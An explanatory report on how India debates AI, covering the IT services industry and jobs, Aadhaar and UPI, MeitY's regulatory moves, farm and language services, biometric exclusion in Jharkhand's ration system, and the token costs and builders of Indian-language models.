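# How India Debates AI: Development, Jobs, Sovereignty and Risk

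## India's AI economy, institutions and main voices

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a national policy issue in India in 2018, when NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published the country's first national AI strategy. Since then, officials, technologists, business leaders, journalists and campaigners have debated its uses and possible harms. Many see it as a way to bring credit, schooling or medical advice to people earlier services didn't reach. Others ask whether India will own any of the technology or only rent it from American companies. Campaigners point to deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) and surveillance, software workers worry about their jobs, and a smaller group takes seriously the claim that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

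They also disagree about law. For several years ministers held that existing laws could deal with AI, but that changed during 2026. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). In October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). The paper was still overdue on 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

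### The IT services industry

In India "IT services" means writing, testing and running software, and handling business processes such as payroll, for clients who are mostly abroad. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech are the best-known Indian firms. The figure that people usually quote for the industry's size, about $315 billion in annual revenue, comes from its trade association, and it covers a good deal more than this. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) breaks down the estimate for the financial year ending in March 2026:

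| Segment | Revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|
| IT services in the narrow sense | 149 |
| Engineering and product research | 63 |
| Business process work | 59 |
| Software products | 23 |
| Hardware | 21 |

Most people who worry about AI and Indian jobs have in mind the outsourcing of software and business processes, which comes to a little over $200 billion. Exports bring in $246 billion, 78% of total revenue.

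NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026) estimates that the technology services sector contributes nearly 7% of India's gross domestic product, though that share is based on an older revenue figure of $265 billion. It puts India's share of the world market for these services at nearly a fifth and the American share of the sector's exports at almost 60%. Changes in how American companies buy software work therefore affect Bengaluru quickly.

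The industry employed 5.95 million people in the year to March 2026, up from 5.82 million a year earlier, The Core reported, citing Nasscom figures. That is a small workforce for a country of nearly one and a half billion, but the jobs mattered socially because of what they paid and who could get them. Revenue works out to about $53,000 per employee, while India's output per person is roughly $3,000. Not all of that revenue goes to salaries, but it left room to pay new graduates well above what most other employers offered.

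Those jobs were plentiful because firms billed clients by the hour and had to hire in order to grow. The large firms recruited thousands of engineering graduates straight from college and trained them on the job. A young person from a small town could get in without capital or a family business, and a few years' salary could support a home loan and a younger sibling's fees. The jobs were never open to everyone, since they required a degree and workable English, but they gave many families their first professional income. This arrangement is now under strain. The big outsourcers increasingly tie fees to results instead of hours, according to *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Vietnamese outlet Tuoi Tre News.

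### Why so many people remain outside the digital economy

An industry of this kind can grow very large without most of the country going online, because its main customers are abroad. It delivers its work by cable from offices in a handful of cities and employs about 0.4% of the population.

Estimates of how many Indians are still offline depend on whether they count households or people. The National Statistics Office surveyed households in early 2025 and found that 86.3% had internet access at home and 85.5% had at least one smartphone. Business Today (2026) reported that the Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body, found 958 million people who were active internet users and about 579 million, or 38% of the population, who were not. Both sets of figures can be right, because the association's total is so large that it must include children, and a household's only smartphone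 often belongs to one member.

Indians differ more in digital skills than in phone use. Nine in ten men and four in five women aged 15 and over said in a government survey that they used a mobile phone, Tewari (2025) noted in *Why India needs to urgently address gender gap in digital skills*. But only 49% of people in that age group said they could carry out a banking transaction online, according to Factly's *Data* (2025), which analysed the same survey of 142,065 people. The share among rural women was 30%, up from 17% in the 2022–23 survey, compared with 73% among urban men. Only 8.3% of rural women said they knew how to report online fraud on the official portal. These figures are self-reported, and some people will have overstated their skills.

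### Aadhaar and UPI

Much of the official case for AI relies on digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems on which public bodies and private companies build their own services. Officials hope AI can spread through the same systems.

Aadhaar is a national identity scheme that links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. A bank or welfare office can send the number with a fingerprint or a one-time code to the Unique Identification Authority of India, which checks whether they match. About 1.34 billion people hold a live number, and the authority has completed more than 170 billion such checks, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). The ministry reports in *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (2026) that over 3,100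 benefit schemes use Aadhaar.

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people transfer money instantly between bank accounts by phone, whichever bank or payment app each side uses. It handled 24.72 billion transactions worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026 (IANS, *Festive cheer*, 2026) and 86.7% of all payment transactions by number in the first half of that year (IANS, *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes*, 2026). In a government survey, more than 80% of Indians who bank online said UPI was the only way they knew how to do so.

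### The government bodies

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads AI policy. It drafts the rules for online services, sends companies notices about how it expects them to behave, and is preparing the promised consultation paper.

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the government's spending programme for AI, in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees for computing power, datasets, Indian models and training. Most visibly, the mission gives start-ups and researchers subsidised access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. It had 38,000 GPUs by February 2026 and was adding about 20,000 more, according to *India’s AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026).

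CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, works under MeitY. It coordinates the response to cyberattacks, and since 2022 it has required companies to report breaches within six hours. It also issues warnings about software flaws, so it has a direct interest in AI models that can find them.

None of the three licenses AI models. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that by April 2026 a newer body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to press for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots.

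### Intermediaries and advisories

Most of the Indian rules that touch AI rely on the legal category of "intermediary", which is older than the technology. The Information Technology Act 2000 defines an intermediary as someone who stores or transmits data on behalf of others. This includes telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces and social media sites, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. In 2008 Parliament exempted intermediaries from liability for other people's information.

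Section 79 of the Act contains the exemption, which lawyers call safe harbour. A company qualifies if it only provides access to a system over which others communicate. It can also qualify if it does not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter what it contains. UNODC's *Section 79* (2000) reproduces the wording of these conditions. In both cases the company must observe due diligence. The government spelled out those duties in the IT Rules of 2021, as Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Indias Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* describes. A platform that neglects them loses its protection, and a court can then hold it responsible for what its users post.

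Some AI services fit this scheme awkwardly. A site where users share AI-made pictures fits because it carries other people's content, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so it is hard to say whose words it carries. ANI (2026) reports in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* that when members of Parliament asked about this in July 2026, the government replied that the answer "depends upon the nature of the service provided". That leaves the question open to dispute for each service, which matters because a company outside the category has neither the duties nor the legal protection.

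An advisory tells companies how the ministry expects them to act. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. On 2 December 2026, for example, MeitY issued an advisory asking platforms to show users the government takedown notices that affect them, as Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported. Companies rarely ignore advisories because the ministry also writes the rules on which their safe harbour depends. But they could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without any defined penalty.

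MeitY has proposed to end that freedom. A draft of 30 March 2026 would make compliance with written advisories a condition of safe harbour, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that this was still a proposal in late August, when an official said the ministry might bring it into force separately from the rest of the draft.

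### Who speaks, and who is seldom heard

Ministers and officials have the most influence on the debate. Vaishnaw runs the railways and information ministries as well as IT, and his remarks on the sidelines of a conference can become the day's AI news. Company founders and chief executives are the next most influential group. Some have worked on state systems. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, was the first chair of the authority that runs Aadhaar. Start-ups such as Sarvam AI, which builds language models for Indian languages, argue for cheap computing power and light regulation, and several of them rely on the IndiaAI Mission for their chips.

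Digital rights groups are the most persistent critics. The Delhi-based Internet Freedom Foundation warned that the March draft would give MeitY "uncanalised power", according to ThePrint. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that platforms would have to obey executive instructions, whereas before they had waited for a court order or a formal notification. Think tanks and academics supply much of the longer analysis, some of it from abroad; Nachiappan, for instance, works in Singapore. They do not consistently take either side. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, wants an Indian AI law that borrows from Europe's, builds on DPI and binds the state as tightly as it binds business.

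Foreign readers mostly follow this debate through the English-language press, but Indian-language papers cover it too. In July the Hindi edition of Business Standard published Ashutosh Ojha's *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी* ("Preparing strict rules on AI"), which reported that a new law might impose a risk framework on companies launching AI services (ओझा, 2026). In October the Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi (2026) reported Vaishnaw's plans and announced in its headline that a law to control AI would come soon. Both articles start from what the government intends. Coverage in more languages widens the audience, but it doesn't necessarily mean that reporters quote a wider range of people.

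There is little record of what nearly everyone else thinks. Rural women, welfare claimants and people who do not use the internet appear mostly as the intended beneficiaries of other people's plans. Junior IT staff are hardly better represented. NITI Aayog's roadmap for the industry, which discusses retraining on a huge scale, thanks nine experts, none of whom represents employees: six company executives and consultants, two NITI Aayog staff and a Nasscom vice-president. Even the views of those who answer the government's consultations may never become public, because MeitY promised not to disclose the submissions on its March draft. Outsiders can learn what a company or campaign group asked for only if it publishes its own letter.

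### Turning points, 2018 to 2026

- **June 2018:** NITI Aayog publishes a national AI strategy.
- **February 2021:** The government issues the IT Rules that define intermediaries' duties.
- **26 December 2023:** MeitY sends platforms an advisory on deepfakes.
- **1 March 2024:** A MeitY advisory demands government permission for untested AI models; the ministry drops the demand on 15 March.
- **7 March 2024:** The cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission.
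- **November 2025:** MeitY publishes AI governance guidelines that rely on existing law.
- **10 February 2026:** MeitY amends the IT Rules to require labels on AI-generated content.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit, the source of the voluntary New Delhi Declaration.
- **30 March 2026:** MeitY proposes to make its advisories binding on intermediaries.
- **3 July 2026:** Krishnan says India may need a new AI law.
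- **8 October 2026:** Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month.
- **6 December 2026:** The paper remains unpublished, and MeitY cites advances in AI models.

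## The case for AI as a means of inclusion

NITI Aayog published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All". Banks and manufacturers were already using AI because it was profitable, but small farmers and village clinics could spend very little on it, however much they stood to gain. NITI Aayog argued that the government should lead in sectors such as farming and health care, where the benefit to society is far larger than any profit a company could make. It wanted India to pursue "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth" (revenue growth).

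NITI Aayog chose five sectors on this basis: health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport. The consultancy McKinsey had placed agriculture in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the value AI could create there. NITI Aayog took the low ranking as a reason for the state to step in, since private firms were unlikely to.

For every 1,000 people, India had 0.76 doctors and 1.3 hospital beds, while the World Health Organization recommends one doctor and 3.5 beds. More than a fifth of new patients at Tata Memorial Hospital, a cancer centre in Mumbai, came from four states in the north and east, travelling over 1,800 kilometres on average. NITI Aayog hoped that software that could read scans or detect disease early would do some of the work of specialists in places that had few of them.

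NITI Aayog's strategy acknowledged that India was "some distance away" from regularly producing pioneering AI. It proposed that India adapt what others had invented while building up its own research, and pass on what worked to other developing countries. A tool for diagnosing tuberculosis in India, for example, could later be used in South-East Asia or Africa. NITI Aayog called this the "AI Garage for 40% of the world". The strategy deliberately left out costs and execution. Its estimate that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth rate by 2035 came from Accenture, a consultancy that also helped to produce the document.

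### Nilekani's argument

Nandan Nilekani made a similar argument before the strategy existed. In February 2017 he told an audience in Bengaluru that India could not train enough doctors and teachers in time, according to Founding Fuel's *What to do about artificial intelligence* (2017). He pointed out that if it takes 25 years to get every child educated, the children will be adults by then. He proposed using AI to deliver health care, education and finance to a billion people. He was comparing AI with what poor people have now, which is often nothing, rather than with a good doctor. That comparison seems fair for a village without a clinic, but less fair where the state could afford to hire a nurse.

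Nilekani has since built a fuller argument, which starts from India's record. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he shared a stage with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Nilekani praised how quickly models were improving but called diffusion "a different ballgame", as Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reported. Spreading a technology takes institutions, policy, public trust and negotiations with both established companies and newcomers. India had already done all of this with Aadhaar and UPI. *India Will Become A Leader In Applied AI* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that in August he said the country would apply AI at the scale of the whole population, "just like we did with DPI".

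The record of Aadhaar and UPI is real, but it may not carry over to AI as easily as he suggests. Each does something narrow, matching a fingerprint or transferring money, and the result is easy to check. A chatbot can recommend the wrong dose of pesticide to a farmer, and nobody may find out until the crop fails. Aadhaar also grew partly because people needed it to claim benefits, while people will use a voice assistant only if they find it useful.

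Nilekani also believes that most of the value will come from using AI rather than inventing it. Amodei partly agreed, saying at the summit that even if models stopped improving, "the economic impact could be much greater than it is", because companies are slow to adopt them. On 6 August, Nilekani told the India Policy Forum, an economics conference in Delhi, that the West was concentrating on larger models, chips and data centres, and that "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised", meaning that buyers will be able to get it cheaply from many sellers. He expects the value to move to applications, where he thinks India can lead, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026) reports that he added in October that AI was not a winner-takes-all technology and would have a huge number of players.

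This forecast matters because an Indian start-up can switch suppliers and keep most of what it earns if many firms sell similar models, but could face higher prices or lose access if two or three firms control the best ones. Some of Nilekani's own remarks suggest the second outcome. He said in 2025 that AI would obviously concentrate wealth and power and that "we can't fight that", as Business Today's *AI’s power imbalance* (2025) reported. The risk of depending on a few suppliers is one reason others want India to build large models itself. Both speakers at the summit had a commercial interest in quick adoption, since Anthropic sells models and Infosys sells the work of installing them.

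In the August speech, Nilekani said India's biggest AI opportunity was to make the technology available by voice and in Indian languages. Governance Now's *How India uses AI in the field of culture and languages* describes the obstacles he has in mind: systems that don't understand local languages or accents, complicated screens, and a reliance on reading and typing. A person who can speak to a service avoids most of them. The surveys give this some support, because far more Indians use a mobile phone than can make a banking transaction online. But a voice service still requires a phone, and it can't help people who have never heard of it.

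Nilekani concludes from these premises that India should become "the use-case capital of the world". He would begin with a result, such as a billion people learning better or hundreds of millions of farmers earning more, and work backwards to the technology. He warned in February that a backlash was inevitable without responsible diffusion. Prime Minister Narendra Modi reasoned similarly in October. IANS reported that he credited cheap mobile data with bringing online lessons to small-town students and new customers to village shopkeepers.

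### Bhashini

MeitY launched Bhashini in July 2022 to supply language tools for other services to use. For example, a pension office that wants a voice line can connect to Bhashini instead of building its own speech software. One model turns the caller's speech into text, and another translates the text into a language that the office's system uses. Bhashini then translates the answer into the caller's language and converts it to speech. By March 2026 the platform supported 36 languages in text and 23 by voice, according to News On AIR (2026), the public broadcaster's news service.

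News On AIR counted more than 500 government websites using Bhashini. The government reported in February 2026 that Bhashini had over 450 active customers and 1.2 million downloads. The number of downloads is less than 0.1% of India's population, but many people presumably use Bhashini only through other sites.

Bhashini processes over 15 million "inferences" a day, and the trade article *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models* put the running total above six billion. These figures are hard to interpret because an inference is a single run of a model, and one spoken question and its answer can take four: speech to text, translation, translation back, and text to speech. If all the traffic were of that kind, 15 million inferences would amount to fewer than four million exchanges.

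These totals also don't show who the users were. A student in Pune translating an assignment counts the same as a widow in Odisha asking about her pension, and the totals don't show whether the translation was right or the widow got her money. Officials seem to realise that people need help to use the service. Bhashini and NITI Aayog agreed in August 2026 to develop voice bots for particular sectors and collect speech samples from the public. They also planned training across districts so that people with little digital experience could use the tools, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Digital India BHASHINI Division and NITI Aayog sign SoI* (2026).

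### Advice for farmers

The agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched an AI advice service called Bharat-VISTAAR in Jaipur on 16 February 2026. Free Press Journal's *Bharat VISTAAR agriculture AI tool launched in India* reported that farmers can dial 155261 from any phone, without an app or internet connection, and ask a question aloud. The service covers crop management, weather, market prices, pests, soil and ten central government schemes, according to NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*.

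This closely matches what Nilekani describes, except for the language. ICAR (2026), the state agricultural research council, presented it as a tool for giving farmers information "in their own language", but at launch it worked only in Hindi and English. Farmers who spoke only Tamil or Bengali had to wait for a later phase. An older chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, already worked in 11 regional languages and, according to the government, had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025.

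Farmers also have to find and use these services. Kisan Sarathi, which connects farmers with agricultural experts, had 29.5 million registered users in June 2026, fewer than a fifth of them women. According to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026), about 28.9 million had registered in person at a local farm science centre, and only 21,517 through a mobile app. The service had handled 1.92 million queries in nearly five years, so at least nine in ten registered farmers had never submitted a query.

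Monsoon forecasts have the best evidence of any farm service. Farmers who sow on the first showers can lose their seedlings if a dry spell follows, and those who wait too long lose part of the season. In an experiment in the southern state of Telangana, University of Chicago researchers gave farmers a forecast a month ahead. The farmers changed what they invested in planting and made substantial savings, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, a related group at the same university. Precision Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, similarly reports in *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* that farmers who learned the season would be shorter than they expected planted less land.

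For the summer crop of 2025, the agriculture ministry texted AI monsoon forecasts to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states. The Chicago initiative had led an evaluation of forecasting models, with researchers from Indian institutes, to help the ministry choose one, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* reports that the chosen model correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's advance north. The government reported that between 31% and 52% of the farmers surveyed changed their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts.

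That is a large response to a text message, but the government's figure covers farmers' decisions, not their harvests or incomes. Projecting from the research so far, the Chicago economist Michael Kremer estimates that such forecasts are likely to generate more than $100 for farmers for every dollar the government spends. The case for the programme therefore depends on the results of the Telangana experiment holding across 13 states with different crops and rainfall. The programme is also weak evidence for voice technology, because the AI-produced forecast reached farmers as an ordinary text message that someone had to read.

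### Aadhaar at the ration shop

The main objection to Nilekani's argument comes from welfare programmes, where people needed Aadhaar to keep getting benefits they already received. They could lose those benefits if the system failed, whereas a farmer who misses the forecast is no worse off than before. In a system built for a billion people, even a small failure rate can exclude a great many.

India's public distribution system has supplied subsidised grain to about 800 million people. A low-income household was entitled to five kilos per person each month, collected from a local ration shop. In the eastern state of Jharkhand, the government began to require an Aadhaar fingerprint check before households could collect their grain. A labourer's worn fingertips, a weak signal or a ration card not linked to an Aadhaar number could stop the transaction.

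After the fingerprint check became compulsory in Ranchi district, cardholders received only 49% of the grain due to them, according to an analysis of government data by the economist Jean Drèze that Scroll.in reported in 2016. The figure doesn't distinguish grain withheld because of failed fingerprint checks from grain stolen by shopkeepers. In June 2017, Drèze and colleagues surveyed 890 households in 32 Jharkhand villages and concluded that the checks had brought "pain without gain". Widows, the elderly and manual workers had the most trouble with them.

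The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested the same policy in a randomised trial across 132 local areas, 87 of which got the checks early. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Drèze and co-authors, points out that the trial supported the paper's conclusion. The checks on their own excluded some people and made it costlier for others to collect their grain. They also failed to reduce corruption, because fake cards made up at most 3% of the total and much of the theft consisted of giving real customers less than their full ration, which a shopkeeper could still do after scanning their fingers.

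In 2017 Jharkhand made matters worse by cancelling ration cards with no Aadhaar number attached and calling them fake. The state's own figures for the number cancelled range from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Most of the cards belonged to real people, who tended to be poorer, less educated and from lower castes. One belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died that September after prolonged hunger, according to Drèze and co-authors.

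In July the state also began reducing each shop's new supply by the amount of grain that digital records showed as undistributed. Many shopkeepers had already disposed of that grain. In the first month an additional 1.6 million people in the 87 areas got no ration, and the state suspended the measure within four months.

Both teams found serious harm, but they disagree about what Jharkhand gained. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, report that corruption fell over the reforms as a whole, while 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze and co-authors, objecting to earlier summaries of the same research, had argued that theft fell only during those four chaotic months, when the state was recovering grain that shopkeepers had already taken, and that roughly half the reduction in supply came out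 of customers' rations. Their reading fits the trial better, because the randomised part of the study found no gain. The evidence for a gain is a before-and-after comparison of a policy that soon collapsed.

### What safeguards can do

Defenders of Aadhaar reply that Jharkhand managed a useful tool badly. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that biometric checks reduced theft in several settings. Whether they hurt beneficiaries depended on the rules around them. Andhra Pradesh used biometric smartcards to pay pensions and rural jobs scheme wages. If a scanner failed, staff could take a fingerprint on paper, or a trusted local official could vouch for the person. Jharkhand's ration system relied on a one-time code sent by text message as its fallback, but few of its customers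 had a reliable phone number correctly linked to Aadhaar.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks biometric systems are bound to exclude people, but a weaker defence of the officials who ran Jharkhand's system, since Muralidharan and colleagues had published on the Andhra Pradesh programme in 2016, a year before the mass cancellation of cards. Drèze and co-authors would prefer smartcards in ration shops too. They also note that, without any fingerprint checks, the share of Jharkhand's grain lost to theft and waste fell from 80–85% in the early and middle 2000s to about 20% by early 2017. They credit a wider entitlement to rations, computerised records and better public knowledge of what people were owed.

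The risk that an AI service will exclude people depends largely on whether they can do without it. The risk is small for a forecast or helpline that farmers are free to ignore. It grows if an office uses AI to decide who qualifies for a benefit, or closes its counter because a voice bot now answers questions. Once the counter closes, a person whose accent the bot can't follow can be left with nowhere to go, even if the bot isn't compulsory.

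Officials might not notice, either. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that administrative records alone generally can't show how much of a benefit goes missing or why. They want governments to ask beneficiaries about their experience in real time, fix problems quickly, and put improving that experience ahead of saving money. Bhashini's daily total has the same limitation as the ration records. It counts the requests the models processed, so a caller who gave up halfway may look much like one who got an answer.

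## The case for Indian-built and Indian-language models

A voice bot can also fail a caller because its model was trained on very little text in the caller's language. Most large language models were trained mainly on English. Many Indians want models of their own for this reason, and also for cultural fit, national security and pride. They often treat these four reasons as one, although each calls for a different remedy.

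The simplest argument for Indian-built and Indian-language models is language coverage. India's constitution lists 22 languages. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, said in November 2026 that almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

Cultural fit is harder to assess. A model can write correct Tamil but give no useful answers about Indian exams or ration cards. Its makers may have checked it for prejudice against American minorities without considering caste. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a test called BharatBBQ, which replaces the social categories of an American bias test with Indian ones.

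The security argument is about dependence on foreign AI. In *India’s Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, Palit and Kaur (2026) warn that foreign companies and governments could control access, features and prices, much as countries already exploit their control of rare earths and semiconductors. Raghavan also worries that Indians' questions go abroad and help improve foreign models. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this to India's colonial trade, when it exported cotton and imported cloth.

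Pride is part of the case for Indian models, though people rarely give it as a reason. In February 2025 Vaishnaw asked why India couldn't do with language models what it had done with Chandrayaan, its low-cost Moon programme. The Wadhwani Foundation's *India’s pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)* warns against "vanity-driven AI nationalism".

Running a foreign model on servers in Mumbai would keep Indians' data in India but would not improve the model's Tamil. An American company could improve its model's Tamil and still cut off India's access in a crisis.

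### Altman's "hopeless" remark

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, visited India in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, an investor who used to run Google's business in the region, asked him whether Indian start-ups could build something like ChatGPT. Anandan had in mind a team with about $10 million, according to Bhagat (2023) in *Sam Altman isn’t totally wrong. Five reasons why India lags in innovation*.

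Altman replied that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", the large general models on which others build products. He added that it was competitors' job to try anyway, and that he believed both things. Dixit (2023) quotes the full answer in *Sam Altman says 'hopeless' for India to train ChatGPT-like AI*, and it doesn't mention India. But C. P. Gurnani, then head of the IT services firm Tech Mahindra, tweeted that Altman had called it hopeless for Indian companies to compete, and ended with "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". Anandan responded more gently, thanking Altman for a clear answer and saying that 5,000 years of history had taught people never to underestimate the Indian entrepreneur.

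Not everyone was offended. Chetan Bhagat, a popular novelist and columnist, used the episode to list reasons why India lags in innovation.

Altman returned to India in February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported results close to those of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. He told Vaishnaw on stage that people had perhaps taken his remark out of context, Storyboard18 reported. He still thought staying at the frontier was expensive, but said small reasoning models were now "doable". Tech Mahindra did take up the challenge in a modest way. The government later chose its research lab as one of 12 organisations to build Indian models.

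### Too little text

Developers of Indian-language models soon run short of training text. Models learn from trillions of tokens, or short pieces of text, mostly collected from the web. Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Telugu, Marathi and Gujarati together make up only about 0.5% of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, according to *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025).

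AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, has done the most to fill the gap. A collection from 2020 had 2.7 billion tokens in ten languages. Sangraha, which AI4Bharat released in 2024, has 251 billion tokens in 22 languages, but the usual English collections have 5 to 15 trillion, according to *BhashaKritika* (2025). The Indian-language text is also unevenly spread. In AI4Bharat's 2022 collection, the 11 languages with the least text together had about 1.1 billion of the 14.4 billion tokens in Indian languages, according to *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022).

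Developers now make up the shortfall with machine translation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the American chipmaker Nvidia used one of Google's Gemma models to translate English documents into 12 Indian languages. This produced about 2.5 trillion tokens, about ten times the size of Sangraha. The translations should teach a model grammar and vocabulary, but they cover the same subjects as the English originals, so a model could learn fluent Odia from them without learning much about Odisha.

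### Why Odia costs more than English

Even with enough text, a model has to read it efficiently, which depends on its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A computer stores an English letter as one byte and an Odia character as three. The tokenizer's developers start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the pairs that appear together most often in a sample of text. Common English words soon become single tokens. If the sample contains hardly any Odia, the three bytes of an Odia character never merge, so each character takes three tokens.

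*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) gives the example of a 37-character Odia sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state". A tokenizer adapted for Indian scripts splits it into 21 tokens. The tokenizer of Sarvam-M, a model Sarvam AI released in 2025, has a vocabulary of the same size but needs 99 tokens, because none of its 131,072 entries contains an Odia character. Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on a model from the French company Mistral and kept Mistral's tokenizer.

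Researchers compare tokenizers by their fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Shravan measured it on the same 2,009 sentences in each language:

| Language | OpenAI GPT-OSS | Google Gemma 3 | Sarvam-M | Sarvam 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| Hindi | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.94 | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 2.36 | 3.59 | 2.36 |
| Odia | 6.79 | 4.83 | 18.18 | 1.97 |

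OpenAI's tokenizer splits 1,000 words of English into 1,220 tokens and 1,000 words of Odia into 6,790. Companies charge by the token, so the Odia text costs 5.6 times as much to process. Answers in Odia also take longer, because a model writes one token at a time.

A model can work with only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so using more tokens per word also reduces how much text it can take in. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English but only 19,000 of Odia. With Sarvam 30B's tokenizer, the same window would hold about 65,000 words of Odia.

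Fertility exaggerates the problem for some languages. Tamil often expresses in one word what English spreads over several, which raises its number of tokens per word. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, avoid this by comparing total tokens for sentences with the same meaning. With the tokenizer OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, Tamil needs 1.98 times as many tokens as English, while the fertility figures suggest 2.6. Hindi needs 1.57 times as many, Odia 5.01 and Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, 13.72. Sarvam's two newest models stay at or below 2.5 in all 25 combinations of language and script tested.

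They also estimated what an imaginary customer service bot handling 100,000 chats a month would cost. On OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, it would cost about 9,400 rupees in English and 47,300 in Odia, compared with 3,600 and 5,100 on Sarvam 105B. Most of Sarvam's advantage in English comes from its low price per token, which it has since cut further. People who type Hindi in Latin letters, as many do on their phones, largely avoid the extra cost. Hindi typed this way and mixed with English needs only 1.28 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's tokenizer.

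This is a real handicap for Odia and Santali, but it doesn't prove that India must train its own models. Google's tokenizer does exactly as well as Sarvam's in Hindi and Tamil. Developers can also improve an existing tokenizer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a vocabulary change that cut the average across eight Indian languages from 3.5 tokens per word to 2.2. Tokenizers from Indian companies aren't always better, either. In Shravan's test of 11 Indian languages, the tokenizer of Krutrim-1, an early model from the Bengaluru start-up Krutrim, averages 5.03 tokens per word, against 3.10 for OpenAI's.

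### The builders

The largest Indian models come from Sarvam. It launched Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B at the AI Impact Summit on 18 February 2026, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026), and released them for anyone to download. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns. Both are "mixture of experts" models, which cost less to run because they use only some of their parameters for each token. The smaller model uses 2.4 billion per token and the larger about 10 billion.

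Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports training the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion. All of Sangraha would make up about 2% of the larger model's training text. So although Sarvam devoted a substantial share of the text to the ten most spoken Indian languages, its models must have learned mostly from English, computer code and machine-generated text.

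Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's chief executive, said at the launch that the company had built everything "from scratch, with no data dependency". That is slightly overstated. Sarvam itself mentions taking prompts from open datasets, and Open Source For You (2026) reports that Nvidia gave technical support. The training took place entirely in India, but on a type of hardware that India has to import.

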